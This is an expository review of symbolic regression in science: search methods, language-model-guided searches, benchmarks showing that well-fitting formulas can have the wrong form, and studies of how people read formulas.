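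The library limits the answer even more than the threshold does. Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted the swing of a damped pendulum with two formulas. The first, e^(−x)·cos(6x), is a decay multiplied by an oscillation, and a physicist can see both at once. The second is a weighted sum of five cosines. It also predicts well beyond the training data, but it doesn't make it clear that the pendulum is slowing down. A library that contains only cosines can produce only the second kind of formula.

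SISSO, short for sure independence screening and sparsifying operator, is a popular method in materials science. The user starts with basic properties of the atoms in a material, such as their radii and ionisation energies. The program combines these into a huge pool of candidate descriptors, which are quantities used to predict how a substance behaves. With ten properties and the four arithmetic operations, one round of combination adds 225 candidates, and a second round adds more than 137,000, not all of them distinct or consistent in their units. The program keeps the candidates that correlate best with the measured quantity. Then it tries every pair or triple of these as terms in a linear equation, and repeats the screening on whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

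The user chooses the starting properties, the operations, the number of rounds and the number of terms in the final equation. With measurements on only 50 materials, some of those 137,000 candidates will match the data by chance, and each extra round increases that risk. The screening can also choose arbitrarily between closely related properties. An atom's radius and its volume may predict almost equally well, and the one that predicts slightly better in this dataset goes into the formula, even though the other might point a chemist to the mechanism.

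### Starting from a neural network

Symbolic regression struggles with many inputs, which neural networks handle well. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, combined the two methods. They simulated groups of four or eight particles under known forces, such as springs and electric charges, and trained a network to predict each particle's acceleration. One part of the network took a pair of particles and produced a list of numbers, called a "message". The network added up the messages arriving at each particle, and another part turned the sum into an acceleration. After training, Cranmer and colleagues fitted a formula to each part separately, replaced the parts with the formulas, and retuned the constants on the original data.

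Splitting the problem this way makes the search far smaller. If each of two parts could be any of a billion formulas, a direct search would have to cover 10¹⁸ combinations, whereas two separate searches would cover two billion formulas in all. The method only works if the parts match the physics. Here the network added up the effects of pairs, as forces add up in Newton's mechanics, and the search recovered the correct law from the messages for several of the forces.

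The training settings also made a large difference. When the message could hold 100 numbers without any penalty, it bore almost no relation to the true force. For springs in two dimensions, penalizing the size of the messages made them match the force almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.000 (1 is a perfect match). For electric charges in two dimensions, the same penalty gave an R² of 0.004, while limiting the message to two numbers gave 0.947. Cranmer and colleagues could calculate these figures because they had written the force laws themselves. A scientist who doesn't know the law would have to choose between the settings by how well the network predicts and how sensible the formula looks.

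Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, introduced in 2024, get some of their readability from their structure. Each connection carries an adjustable curve instead of a single weight, and the nodes only add their inputs. The networks resemble the explainable boosting machine that sorted the images of cold atoms, except that they stack several layers of curves. After training, the user removes the connections that hardly matter and replaces each remaining curve with a named function, such as a square or an exponential. The program then tunes the constants again.

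A network that combines variables only by addition has to express a product indirectly, for example by writing xy as [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4. The reader then has to recognise the product in the difference of two squares. Matching the curves to named functions also takes judgement, since many functions look alike over a short range. Between the orbits of Earth and Mars, for instance, a straight line stays within 2 percent of a^1.5. The user chooses the network's size and the list of candidate functions, and a scientist who knows the field may well name the curves better than a machine learning specialist.

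### Ranking formulas by description length

PySR's score needs no information about measurement errors, which is partly why the default rule failed on the planets. Description length uses this information. It treats a formula as a way to compress the data and adds up how much information it takes to write down the formula's symbols, its constants and the errors that remain. The best formula is the one with the lowest total. At a Royal Society meeting in April 2025, which Bartlett and colleagues summarise, Harry Desmond recommended description length for ranking the results of exhaustive symbolic regression, a method that tries every formula up to a given length.

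A formula with k symbols drawn from a set of n gets a penalty of k·ln n for its symbols. A miss of size r adds r²/(2σ²), where σ is the measurement uncertainty. Each constant adds more the more digits the data can justify. With a set of eight symbols, the symbol penalty is about 6.2 for a^1.5 and 14.6 for the formula that gave Saturn 61 years, which also has penalties for its three constants. If the planets' orbital periods are uncertain by 0.01 years, the four-day miss on Jupiter adds only 0.6 to the penalty for a^1.5, so its total is much lower.

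If the user instead declares an uncertainty of 0.001, or about nine hours, the penalty for the same miss is 61. The fitted exponent 1.4994 then scores better than 1.5, because the method treats the miss as a real effect. The user no longer has to decide how heavily to penalize an extra symbol, but must supply realistic uncertainties, which physicists and chemists can often do from their knowledge of the experiment. The user still chooses the set of symbols and the maximum length, and trying every formula soon becomes impractical as the length and the number of inputs grow.

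### Searches guided by language models

Many of these choices need experience with the software, and since 2024 researchers have handed some of them to language models. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-SR, in which the model writes equations as short programs and revises them, and LaSR, which collects general ideas such as "exponential decay" and uses them to steer a genetic search. *RISR* (2026) uses the current formula's errors. In the planetary example, the straight line is too low for the Earth, too high for Mars and slightly too low for Jupiter, a pattern that suggests a curve. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) enforces physical constraints while a model generates formulas, and reports good results even with small models.

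Saveliev and colleagues' own system also uses a library of terms, but a language model proposes them. In each round, the model reads a description of the problem and a record of which earlier terms were kept, then proposes about five new ones. An ordinary linear fit gives every term a weight. The program then sets each weight to zero in turn, measures how much the error rises on data that the fit did not use, and keeps the six terms whose removal raises it most. This avoids SINDy's trouble with units, because changing from metres to millimetres changes a term's weight but not the effect of removing it. The user has to describe the variables in words and decide how many terms to keep.

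*Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a language model should decide in a search for formulas. In the arrangement the paper favours, the model chooses the variables, operators, transformations and maximum length, PySR runs the search, and fixed numerical rules determine which formulas to keep. The paper compares this with letting the model write the formulas, letting it choose which ones to keep, two existing systems in which the model does nearly everything, and PySR alone. The tests used 74 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and seven harder problems.

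On the 74 equations, the two most accurate arrangements left the searching to PySR and used the language model only for guidance or selection. Of these, the favoured one was slightly more accurate and varied less from run to run. It used about 4 percent as much language-model text as one of the existing systems and 3 percent as much as the other. Models that wrote the formulas themselves did almost perfectly on familiar laws but failed on unusual ones, including one for bacterial growth. Models that selected formulas did poorly on one of the oscillator problems, which Xie and colleagues attribute to difficulty distinguishing formulas with nearly equal errors.

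The 74 equations are a lenient test, because a language model's training data very likely included Feynman's lectures, so it can guess which operators the equations need. The favoured arrangement also found a short formula for battery life from measurements of lithium-ion batteries, where no equation was known. But Xie and colleagues designed the prompts and numerical rules themselves, and they did not test whether a chemist without their training could get similar results.

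Non-specialists may soon use such arrangements without intending to, since the PySR website now offers a file of instructions for AI agents that run the program. A scientist who works this way can still ask the agent which variables and operators it allowed. Xie and colleagues argue that keeping the model's part separate makes it easier to trace a failure to an unsuitable list, too short a search or too lenient a rule for acceptance. Judging the list takes knowledge of the field. For example, a chemist who sees that the agent left out the exponential for a set of reaction rates can add it and run the search again.

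## When the formula fits but is wrong

When a search ranks formulas by accuracy and length, the law behind the measurements ranks high, but formulas unrelated to that law can too. A scientist may mistake one of these for the law because it is short and has a small error.

### Agreement inside the measured range

Suppose a cup of coffee at 90 degrees Celsius stands in a room at 20 degrees and follows Newton's law of cooling. After t minutes its temperature is

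T = 20 + 70·e^(−0.03t)

Someone who takes readings for half an hour could fit them almost as well with a quadratic:

T = 89.8 − 1.986t + 0.0204t²

During that half hour, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.2 degrees. After an hour, the coffee is at 31.6 degrees, while the quadratic gives 44.1. After an hour and a half, the coffee is at 24.7 degrees, but the quadratic gives 76.3 because its last term makes the predicted temperature rise from the 49th minute.

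Over half an hour, the cooling curve is so smooth that its starting value, slope and curvature describe it to within a fraction of a degree. Any formula with three adjustable constants that can match those values will fit. If the thermometer's readings scatter by half a degree, it takes a hundred or more of them to tell the two formulas apart within the half hour, but a single reading at 60 minutes would be enough.

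Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, made a similar comparison by computer. They fitted polynomials to the first 35 minutes of a cooling curve and chose one by a standard statistical criterion. It matched the readings but then fell below room temperature, while a formula that PySR found extrapolated better. A reader could reject either polynomial without more data, since coffee neither reheats itself nor gets colder than the room. In their other example, x² against x² + log x, the reader has no such clue. At x = 100 the logarithm adds only 4.6 to 10,000, which slight noise would hide, yet near zero it is by far the larger term.

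A simple model with a good score may be one of many, and you can't tell from the score which one matches nature. Rudin uses the existence of many models that fit well, called the Rashomon effect, to argue for simple models, but it is a drawback when the goal is to find the correct formula.

A formula can also lack a whole term if the data don't cover the range where that term matters most. Saveliev and colleagues ran their search 25 times on simulated lung tumours treated with drugs and radiation, whose true equations they knew. Twelve runs found the same six true terms. The other thirteen replaced part of the tumour's growth law with a square root and a logarithm, and their higher error was some sign of the mistake. But no run found the seventh term, which adds cell killing proportional to the square of the radiation dose. The simulated doses never exceeded 2 gray, where that term is a fifth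 as large as the term proportional to the dose. At 10 gray the two would be equal, so the formula would miss half of the radiation's effect.

### Tests with made-up laws

Researchers can measure how often a search returns the true law by inventing the law, calculating data from it and giving a program only the data. Twelve programs entered a 2022 competition of this kind, which de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues describe in *SRBench++*. The developers submitted their own programs without knowing the problems. Two programs failed to beat plain linear regression and a third arrived late, which left nine for the invented laws. (In a separate track, a disease expert rated formulas for COVID-19.)

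The first task had four levels of difficulty. The easiest law was 0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1. The second added the logarithm of a third variable, the third divided the easiest law by 0.2(x₁² + x₂²) + 1, and the hardest also put a sine in the numerator. Most programs fitted all four laws with an R² above 0.9, but only four programs found an exact formula, and none did so at the two harder levels.

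Some of the failures were near misses. For the third law, a program called Operon returned a formula with two square roots that were identical except for one constant, which was 0.19 in one and 0.21 in the other. If both constants are changed to 0.2, the roots combine and the formula becomes the true law. A scientist would have to notice the resemblance and try that change, which is harder than rounding an exponent of 1.4994 to 1.5.

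Another task had 20 variables, but only the ten odd-numbered ones affected the result. The best formula, from PySR, was 7.1x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.27x₆²x₇. It used two irrelevant variables, x₂ and x₆, and left out seven of the ten that mattered. No program recovered the law without irrelevant variables. A chemist who read PySR's formula as a finding would look for an effect of x₆ that did not exist.

A related task added noisy precomputed columns to the data, such as the product of two variables. At the easiest level, PySR and Operon left these columns out in every run and built the products from the variables. At the hardest level, PySR's best formula used three of the noisy columns. A quantity that a scientist calculates from noisy measurements may therefore end up in the formula in place of the real variables.

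Extrapolation was the hardest task for nearly every program. The true curve was S-shaped, flat by x = 15, with a small ripple on top. The programs were fitted to data from −15 to 15 and had to predict values from 15 to 40. Most scored poorly, often with an R² below zero, which is worse than predicting the average everywhere. R² is a harsh measure here because only the ripple varies in the test range, so a formula with the right plateau and no ripple scores about zero. But some scores were so far below zero that the formulas must have missed the plateau too. No program's final formula included the sine term for the ripple.

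The competitors were experts running their own software for up to ten hours on a dataset. Kahlmeyer and Voigt's team worked closer to how a non-specialist would, running five search programs with default settings on 1,000 secret formulas. PySR recovered 29 percent, gplearn 5 percent, and the other three almost none. In a separate test on physics equations, PySR recovered nearly all formulas with up to three operations and almost none with more than 13. Recovery was rarer with more noise and more common with more data.

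### Tiny errors, wrong formulas

*LLM-SRBench*, by Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), has 239 problems that a language model should not be able to answer from memory. For 111 of them, the team took equations from Feynman's lectures and solved them for a different variable. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. For instance, a reaction rate may contain an ordinary term −kA, where A is a concentration, and an unusual saturation term kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

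The team used a language model to judge whether each answer had the right form, regardless of its constants. On 130 sampled answers, it agreed with human judges about 95 percent of the time. The best system found the right form for 31.5 percent of the rearranged equations. For the invented ones, no system exceeded 28 percent in chemistry, biology, physics or materials science.

The materials problems, which concern how a material's stress depends on strain, show that a formula can have a small error and still be wrong. LLM-SR, running on a small language model, had a typical error of about 0.03 percent of the spread in the data, but it found the right form for only 4 percent of the 25 problems. With a different language model, LLM-SR found 20 percent of the forms, while LaSR found 28 percent despite a mean squared error nearly 3,000 times larger. That gap is only about two formulas, too few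 to establish that LaSR is better, but someone comparing errors alone would have chosen LLM-SR.

Newer systems fit far better. *InsightSR* (2026) reports recovering 95 percent of the original textbook equations exactly, a figure that partly reflects how familiar those equations are. The problems with invented terms are a harder test. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, automatically tuned the instructions and workflow of a group of language-model agents that steer a search. Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, instead used a program that adds terms one at a time from a fixed list of ordinary ones, such as powers, sines and exponentials, without knowing what the variables mean.

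The table compares the systems on the same 129 problems. A system passes the accuracy test on a problem if about 95 percent of its predictions for new points within the measured range are within 1 percent of the true value. The figures for the first three systems are the best that Yao and colleagues found in earlier publications. The rules for judging a formula's form differ slightly between rows.

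| System | Passed the accuracy test (%) | Found the right form (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29 | 5 |
| LLM-SR | 41 | 5 |
| SR-Scientist, a language-model agent | 64 | 8 |
| Tuned agents (Li and colleagues) | 57–65 | 10–13 |
| Fixed list of terms (Yao and colleagues) | 78 | 20 |

Even the best system fitted almost four times as many problems as it got right. Yao and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which required a nearly perfect match both inside and outside the measured range. About 40 percent of their formulas passed, twice the share that had the right form. Part of that difference comes from how they judged the forms, since they counted one as correct only if a language model labeled it correct ten times out of ten. But some formulas probably had the wrong form even though they extrapolated well as far as anyone checked.

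A language model's suggestions added almost nothing to the fixed list of terms. But when Yao and colleagues cut the list down to polynomials, the share of problems that passed the accuracy test fell to 28 percent, and the suggestions raised it to 58 percent. The suggestions were better when the model was given the meaning of the variables. Knowledge of the field therefore helped when the list lacked a term that the law needed, and a chemist's knowledge is likely to help in the same situation.

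### The right curve from the wrong reactions

In chemistry and biology, a formula may stand for a mechanism, such as a set of reactions, and a scientist may care more about the reactions than the numbers. In *SysBio-SR*, Rao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eleven methods for finding equations on 198 published models of biological systems. Each model describes how up to five quantities, such as protein concentrations, change over time. The team simulated the models, gave the curves to the methods, and compared the equations they returned with the originals. For 161 systems, the team also checked whether three of the methods had found the right reactions. They scored each list of reactions from 0 to 1, where 1 means it contained every true reaction and no false ones.

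One test case was a 2009 model of an imaginary zombie outbreak. Two methods that build their equations from reactions, SISR and the team's own KineSelect, predicted its course perfectly, even from a new starting point, so the curves alone gave no reason to prefer either. But KineSelect scored 0.92 for identifying the reactions, while SISR scored 0.43.

KineSelect averaged 0.45 over all 161 systems, and SISR averaged 0.39. Scores were far lower for reactions that follow the Michaelis–Menten law, the standard rate law for enzymes. KineSelect scored 0.06 on these, and the other two methods scored zero because they had no terms of that shape. The law may be hard to recover partly because it is nearly linear at low concentrations. It gives the rate as Vx/(K + x), where x is the concentration and V and K are constants. When x stays below a twentieth of K, this differs by less than 5 percent from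 the simpler rate (V/K)x, so the curves contain hardly any evidence that the enzyme can saturate.

Models that extrapolated well did not always identify the right reactions either. In one comparison, when KineSelect could choose among several rate laws, its average R² on new starting points rose from 0.43 to 0.60, but its reaction score fell from 0.39 to 0.32. The reaction score rose to 0.45 only after the team changed how the rule for picking the final model weighed accuracy against simplicity.

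These conditions were easier than those in a laboratory, because the standard curves had 512 points and no noise. But each system had only one curve to learn from, and Rao and colleagues suggest that curves from several starting points might distinguish rival mechanisms. Chemists can often produce these curves by repeating a reaction with different initial concentrations.

### Galaxies and orbits

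Nobody can look up the right formula for real data, but *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation* (Harry Desmond, Deaglan Bartlett and Pedro Ferreira, 2023) describes a way to judge a search anyway. Astronomers can calculate the acceleration of stars and gas in a galaxy from their orbital speed and compare it with the acceleration that the visible matter should cause. The two roughly agree where gravity is strong, but the measured acceleration is larger where gravity is weak. Most astronomers attribute the difference to dark matter. The two accelerations are so closely related that some physicists see a new law of gravity, modified Newtonian dynamics. It predicts that at the weakest accelerations, the measured value is proportional to the square root of the expected one.

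The three astrophysicists ran an exhaustive symbolic regression and ranked the formulas by accuracy and simplicity. In most of the best formulas, the two accelerations were proportional at the strong end, though not clearly equal, and there was little sign of the square root at the weak end. These results would count against modified Newtonian dynamics if the search could reliably detect it. But when the astrophysicists repeated the search on artificial data generated from that theory, they found that the search could not be expected to identify the formula they had put in, or its behaviour at the two ends.

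They concluded that the galaxy data alone can neither demonstrate nor rule out a law of this kind, because the measurements cover too small a range and are too uncertain. An exhaustive search strengthens this conclusion, since no one can object that the program overlooked the right formula. Without the artificial data, a reader could have taken the top-ranked formula as evidence about gravity.

Even when the data are good, a formula can also be wrong because the model it was derived from is wrong. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a neural network of the kind behind language models on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' future positions well. They then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that this should be easy if the network had learned Newton's mechanics.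 The predicted forces were wrong, and symbolic regression on them produced formulas that did not resemble the law of gravity. One contained the sine of one over the sine of a distance. The formula also changed depending on which solar systems the team used.

The network that Cranmer and colleagues built did yield correct force laws, but its structure matched the physics, while Vafa's team used a general-purpose network. The experiment shows that the general-purpose network did not use any trace of Newton's law when it learned the new task, though it may have held one. Reading the formula was useful because any physicist would reject it at once, whereas the orbits were accurate and did not reveal the problem.

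### Narrowing the choice

With a realistic estimate of the noise, a scientist can work out which formulas the data can separate. In the coffee example, readings that scatter by 0.05 degrees would rule out the quadratic after a handful of measurements. The astrophysicists' test with artificial data needs little more than that estimate. A chemist can take the formula that a search returned, generate data from it with the same range and errors as the real measurements, and run the search again, then do the same with the closest rival. If the search doesn't return the formula used to generate the data, its result on the real data is not good evidence for the formula it found there.

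Testing a formula on a range withheld from the search is a tougher check than testing it on random withheld points, because random points lie among the ones the formula has already fitted. Shojaee and colleagues found that systems that recovered more of the right forms also predicted better outside the range they had learned from. That pattern is an average over many problems and can fail, as it does in KineSelect's reaction scores. Experimenters, unlike astronomers, can also find the conditions where the leading formulas' predictions differ most and measure there.

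Constraints remove competing formulas before the search ranks them. Rao and colleagues describe several kinds of constraint. PhySO, a program for physics, builds only formulas with consistent units, and AI Feynman combines unit analysis with symmetry tests. Checking units would not rule out the coffee quadratic, because its constants can be in degrees per minute and degrees per minute squared. It would rule out the sine of a distance, unless a constant cancels the distance's units. Symmetry can rule out formulas too. For example, the gravitational force between two bodies stays the same if their masses are swapped, so a formula that treats the masses differently is wrong however well it fits.

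A chemical reaction that uses up one substance has to produce another. SISR enforces this constraint, unlike a method called FFX. Rao and colleagues found that the two fitted the original curves equally well, with an average R² of 0.66, but from new starting points SISR reached 0.43 and FFX 0.37. The two methods differ in other ways, so the constraint may not account for the whole gap.

A constraint can also exclude the right formula. SISR scored zero on enzyme reactions because it allowed only rates proportional to products of concentrations. A biochemist who knows that enzymes saturate would allow a fraction in the formula before starting the search.

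## How well people can read formulas

A reader could reject several of the wrong formulas above without new data, because coffee does not reheat itself and gravity does not depend on the sine of a distance. But the reader must first understand what the formula does. Most search programs do not check whether people can understand a formula. They count its symbols and treat short formulas as readable.

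Counting symbols is still a common way to measure how interpretable a formula is. Li and colleagues do this for the formulas that *GenSR* finds, and *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) uses a similar count. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) points out that researchers use the terms size, complexity and simplicity interchangeably but calculate them in different ways. A few groups have instead shown formulas to people and recorded how well they could work with them. The results depend heavily on the task people were given.

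### A quiz on random formulas

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, built an online quiz to measure how well people can follow a formula from input to output (simulatability) and make sense of its parts (decomposability). A computer generated 1,000 random formulas from four variables, a few constants, arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each respondent answered four questions on each ability, with four options per question, and rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 4.

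One simulatability question asked which option was closest to the output of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is about −1, so the answer is −41. A decomposability question asked how 5√sin(x − 3.14) behaves as x goes from −1 to 1. For positive x the sine is negative and has no real square root, so the correct answer was that the function is bounded but not always defined. A scientist needs the same skill to notice that a formula for planets becomes infinite between Saturn and Uranus.

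The team emailed students and staff at their own institutions and posted the quiz on Twitter and on a Reddit forum for casual mathematics. In about 35 days, 334 people gave 2,672 answers. The team then described every formula by four counts and pooled the answers for formulas with identical counts. After dropping pools with fewer than ten answers, they had 73 left. The score for each pool was the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A linear fit to these scores gave, as a percentage:

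score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

A formula's size is its total number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations are functions such as sines and square roots, and they are nested when one acts directly on the result of another.

### Short formulas that are hard to read

The formula ab + cd has four variables and three operations, so its size is 7. It loses 1.4 points for size and 1.5 for operations, which leaves 76.2. The formula sin(√(cos x)) has only four symbols, but three of them are non-arithmetic operations. It loses 0.8 points for size, 1.5 for operations, 10.2 for the three functions and 9.0 for two nestings, which leaves 57.6. Counting three nestings instead of two would lower the score to 53.1. By this measure, the shorter formula is much harder to read.

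Delaney's solubility equation has 17 symbols and scores 71.7, also well above the nested function. PySR's default count would rank the equation as the most complex of the three. A sine lowers the fitted score by 4.1 points and a plus sign lowers it by 0.7, so a PySR user who wanted to follow the survey could make a sine count about six times as much as a plus sign.

The score shouldn't be relied on for very long formulas, though. Adding a variable to a sum lowers the score by just 0.9 points, so ab + cd would need about 20 more terms to score as badly as the nested function. Few people would find a sum that long as easy as its score implies, and at 47 symbols it would be longer than any formula in the quiz.

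The fit is also modest. When Virgolin and colleagues predicted each pool from the others, the R² was 0.545, so the four counts explained about half of the variation. Some of the rest is probably chance, since a pool of ten answers with a true success rate of 70 percent will often be off by 15 points. Multiplying by confidence also makes the scores ambiguous. A group that is always right but only half confident gets the same score as a group that is fully confident and right half the time, though the second group is much more likely to accept a bad formula.

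The team asked respondents how familiar they were with formulas, but had too few respondents, with too uneven a spread of expertise, to analyse experts and beginners separately. The fitted score therefore doesn't show what physicists in particular find readable. The random formulas had no scientific meaning, and they did not include the logarithm or eˣ, which chemists use constantly.

Virgolin and colleagues then used the score instead of length in a genetic search. On nine of 13 test problems, the most accurate formulas from this search predicted new data better than those from a search that penalised length. The formulas found using the score were often longer but contained fewer functions. The team considered them easier to read, but did not test this on people.

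### Remembering a formula and calculating with it

An older study gives nearly the opposite ranking for some formulas. Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, showed 25 expressions to 20 people who had or were working towards graduate degrees, in fields from physics to accounting. Participants saw each expression for ten seconds, wrote it down from memory, and rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult).

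Length explained 79 percent of the variation in the ratings, and participants rated nearly every expression of up to seven symbols as easy. But expressions of equal length could get very different ratings. The table shows five of the 25 expressions with their scores from the quiz formula.

| Expression | Symbols | Rated difficulty | Written correctly (of 20) | Score from the quiz formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
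| u(z + x) | 5 | 0.20 | 19 | 77 |
| e^√(log t²) | 5 | 0.25 | 19 | 57 |
| log x + log y − log t − log x | 11 | 0.375 | 12 | 60 |
| tx/u − (y − z)/x | 11 | 0.625 | 2 | 74 |
| 0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x | 19 | 0.75 | 1 | 71 |

Nineteen people could reproduce the nested expression in the second row, because it is just a chain of four familiar operations. Working out its value at t = 3 without a calculator is another matter. The weighted sum in the last row has the same form as Delaney's equation. Only one person remembered it correctly, but anyone with a pencil can calculate it. (The quiz scores for the second and third rows are rough, since the quiz had no logarithms or exponentials.)

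Icke and Rosenberg found that people's ratings of how easy an expression was to read varied with its length and depth of nesting, and that people found an expression easier if it divided into a few compact blocks. The predictions of their equation have a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings, but they fitted its four features to only 25 expressions. They also wrote every expression on one line, without stacked fractions, which probably made division harder to read than it is on a printed page.

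A scientist with a formula on paper needs to calculate with it more than remember it. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested how well people could calculate with other kinds of model. They worked out the output correctly in 717 of 930 cases for a decision tree, 592 for a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and 556 for a neural network. The difference between the last two was too small to be statistically reliable. When people were asked how the output would change with a different input, the counts were 719, 579 and 499. These results suggest that a weighted sum is harder to follow than its reputation as a readable model implies. They don't show that people can read ordinary neural networks, because the networks tested must have been tiny for people to calculate their outputs at all.

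### Which of two formulas people prefer

People can also choose the formula they find clearer. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) showed pairs of formulas to 61 engineering students in Italy and Sweden during a genetic search, and the students clicked on the one they found more interpretable. A neural network learned each student's preferences from the clicks and steered the search towards formulas like the ones that student had chosen. Each run took about ten minutes and used data on either house prices or credit risk.

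Afterwards, the students compared formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones from searches that had penalised length or used the quiz score, without knowing which search had produced each formula. The search method made little difference for simple formulas. For more complex ones on the house-price data, students favoured the personalised search over the length penalty by about 20 percent. On the credit data, where even the complex formulas were mostly sums and differences, they favoured the length penalty by about 7 percent. Length therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to readability when formulas contain only arithmetic, but a worse one when they contain functions.

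The students' preferences were similar on average, though some pairs disagreed strongly. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means unrelated ones, two students' rankings differed by about 0.13. Students' rankings differed from the quiz score's ranking by about 0.20 and from a ranking by length by about 0.25. Some of the agreement with the quiz score was there from the start, because the team had trained each student's network on that score before the first click. The screen also displayed each formula's size, which may have led students to prefer shorter ones.

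The students did not know what the variables meant. Virgolin and colleagues name the lack of domain experts as the study's main limitation.

### Comparing a formula with the right answer

In *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022) asked 23 volunteers to rate how close recovered formulas were to the true ones for 24 physics problems, on a scale from 1 (completely different) to 5 (equivalent). All of the volunteers had doctorates or were studying for one, and their fields included physics, chemistry and materials science.

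The team compared the ratings with two automatic measures, R² and edit distance. R² depends only on the formula's predictions. Edit distance is the number of symbols that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one formula's tree into the other's, divided by the size of the true tree. For example, if the true law is a^1.5 and a search returns 2.157a, both trees have an operation, a variable and a constant. Replacing the power with a multiplication makes them match, so the distance is one third.

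The volunteer scientists tended to give higher ratings to formulas with smaller edit distances (correlation −0.416). Their ratings had practically no correlation with R² (0.005), so their sense of closeness was unrelated to how well the formulas fitted. Similarly, in the previous section's benchmarks, some formulas of the wrong form had tiny errors. Edit distance cannot replace a scientist's judgement either, since it accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the ratings.

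This study's volunteers were the most like the physicists and chemists who would use these models, because they were trained scientists looking at physical laws. But they were shown the true equation, whereas a chemist who searches new data for a formula has to decide from the formula alone whether it makes sense.

### Studies since 2025

The quiz, the memory study, the students' choices and the volunteers' ratings all date from before 2025. More recent work has often used language models as judges and people to check them. *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor* (2025) uses a language model as a cheap substitute for experts to score how closely a formula's structure matches the true one. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five researchers with scientific training labelled 135 answers to check such a judge. When assessing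 a law's structure, they were also shown the hidden true mechanism beside the answer, as Matsubara's volunteers were.

*From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei and Krishnan, 2026) describes a system in which language models examine the cases where an existing model fails and write short formulas to correct it, each with an explanation in words. Two raters scored 230 of these corrections from 1 to 5 on whether someone who knows the field could restate the formula in one sentence, and the average was 4.1. The raters were not domain experts, and the formulas concerned incomes, groups of high-school students and kinds of animals.

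Another part of the study shows that a high readability score does not guarantee correct chemistry. Rezaei and Krishnan took data on making proteins in a test tube and swapped the names of the ingredients. The system still wrote fluent biochemistry, such as a synergy between NAD and spermidine, though the columns with those names held data for folinic acid and HEPES, a buffer. Three language models rated ten of these corrections 4.2 for readability, compared with 4.3 for ordinary ones, but only 2.4 for scientific plausibility, compared with 3.9. The two human raters flagged 80 of 100 such corrections as inconsistent with the true ingredients.

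Explanations in words might help scientists who find formulas difficult. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, believe that even small formulas can be hard for domain experts without a strong mathematical background. They had one language model describe a formula and another reconstruct the formula from the description alone. If the two formulas gave different numbers, the first model wrote a more detailed description, up to five levels of detail. The reconstruction succeeded in 84 percent of 250 runs, mostly from short descriptions. The rate was 90 percent for one set of formulas that fitted their data very badly, so an accurate description does not show that a formula is good. Mayrhuber and colleagues leave to a future study with people whether a chemist would understand the descriptions any better than the formulas.

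### Formulas in familiar quantities

None of these studies measured whether physicists learn anything from reading a formula in familiar quantities. The quiz, the memory test and the students' choices used bare letters such as x₁ and x₂, so an expert would have no physical situation to start from. *How students blend conceptual and formal mathematical reasoning in solving physics problems* (2011) reviews early research in which experts began with the physical situation and moved from there to the mathematics, while novices began by picking equations that contained the right quantities.

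None of the counts include a formula's physical meaning. For example, the rate law for enzymes, Vx/(K + x), has seven symbols and three arithmetic operations, so the quiz formula gives it 76.2, the same score as ab + cd. A biochemist who knows that x is a concentration can see that the rate levels off at V and reaches half of V when x equals K, and can test both predictions in the laboratory. No one can draw such predictions from ab + cd without knowing what the letters stand for.

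Familiar names could also make reading worse, by leading scientists to accept a formula because it contains the quantities they expect. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving one group of physicists a formula with named quantities and units, and another group the same formula in letters. Both groups would then predict what happens outside the measured range and look for planted errors.

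The closest anyone has come to testing how well people can read formulas is a single rating exercise in the 2022 competition for programs that search for formulas, which *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023) describes. A COVID-19 expert read formulas that predicted cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5. The formulas predicted real quantities that the expert knew well. But the screen also showed each formula's accuracy, its simplicity score and graphs of its predictions, so the ratings can't show how much the expert got from reading the formula itself. The ratings also measured trust, and a person can trust a formula without learning anything from it or having good reason to rely on it.

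## Whether readable models lead people to rely on them correctly

The COVID-19 expert in the 2022 competition rated trust, which is a feeling. Researchers who study how people work with AI distinguish it from reliance, which is what a person does with a model's output. Someone can follow a model they distrust because they have nothing better, or praise a model and then ignore its predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore recorded both participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system and how often they chose to use its predictions.

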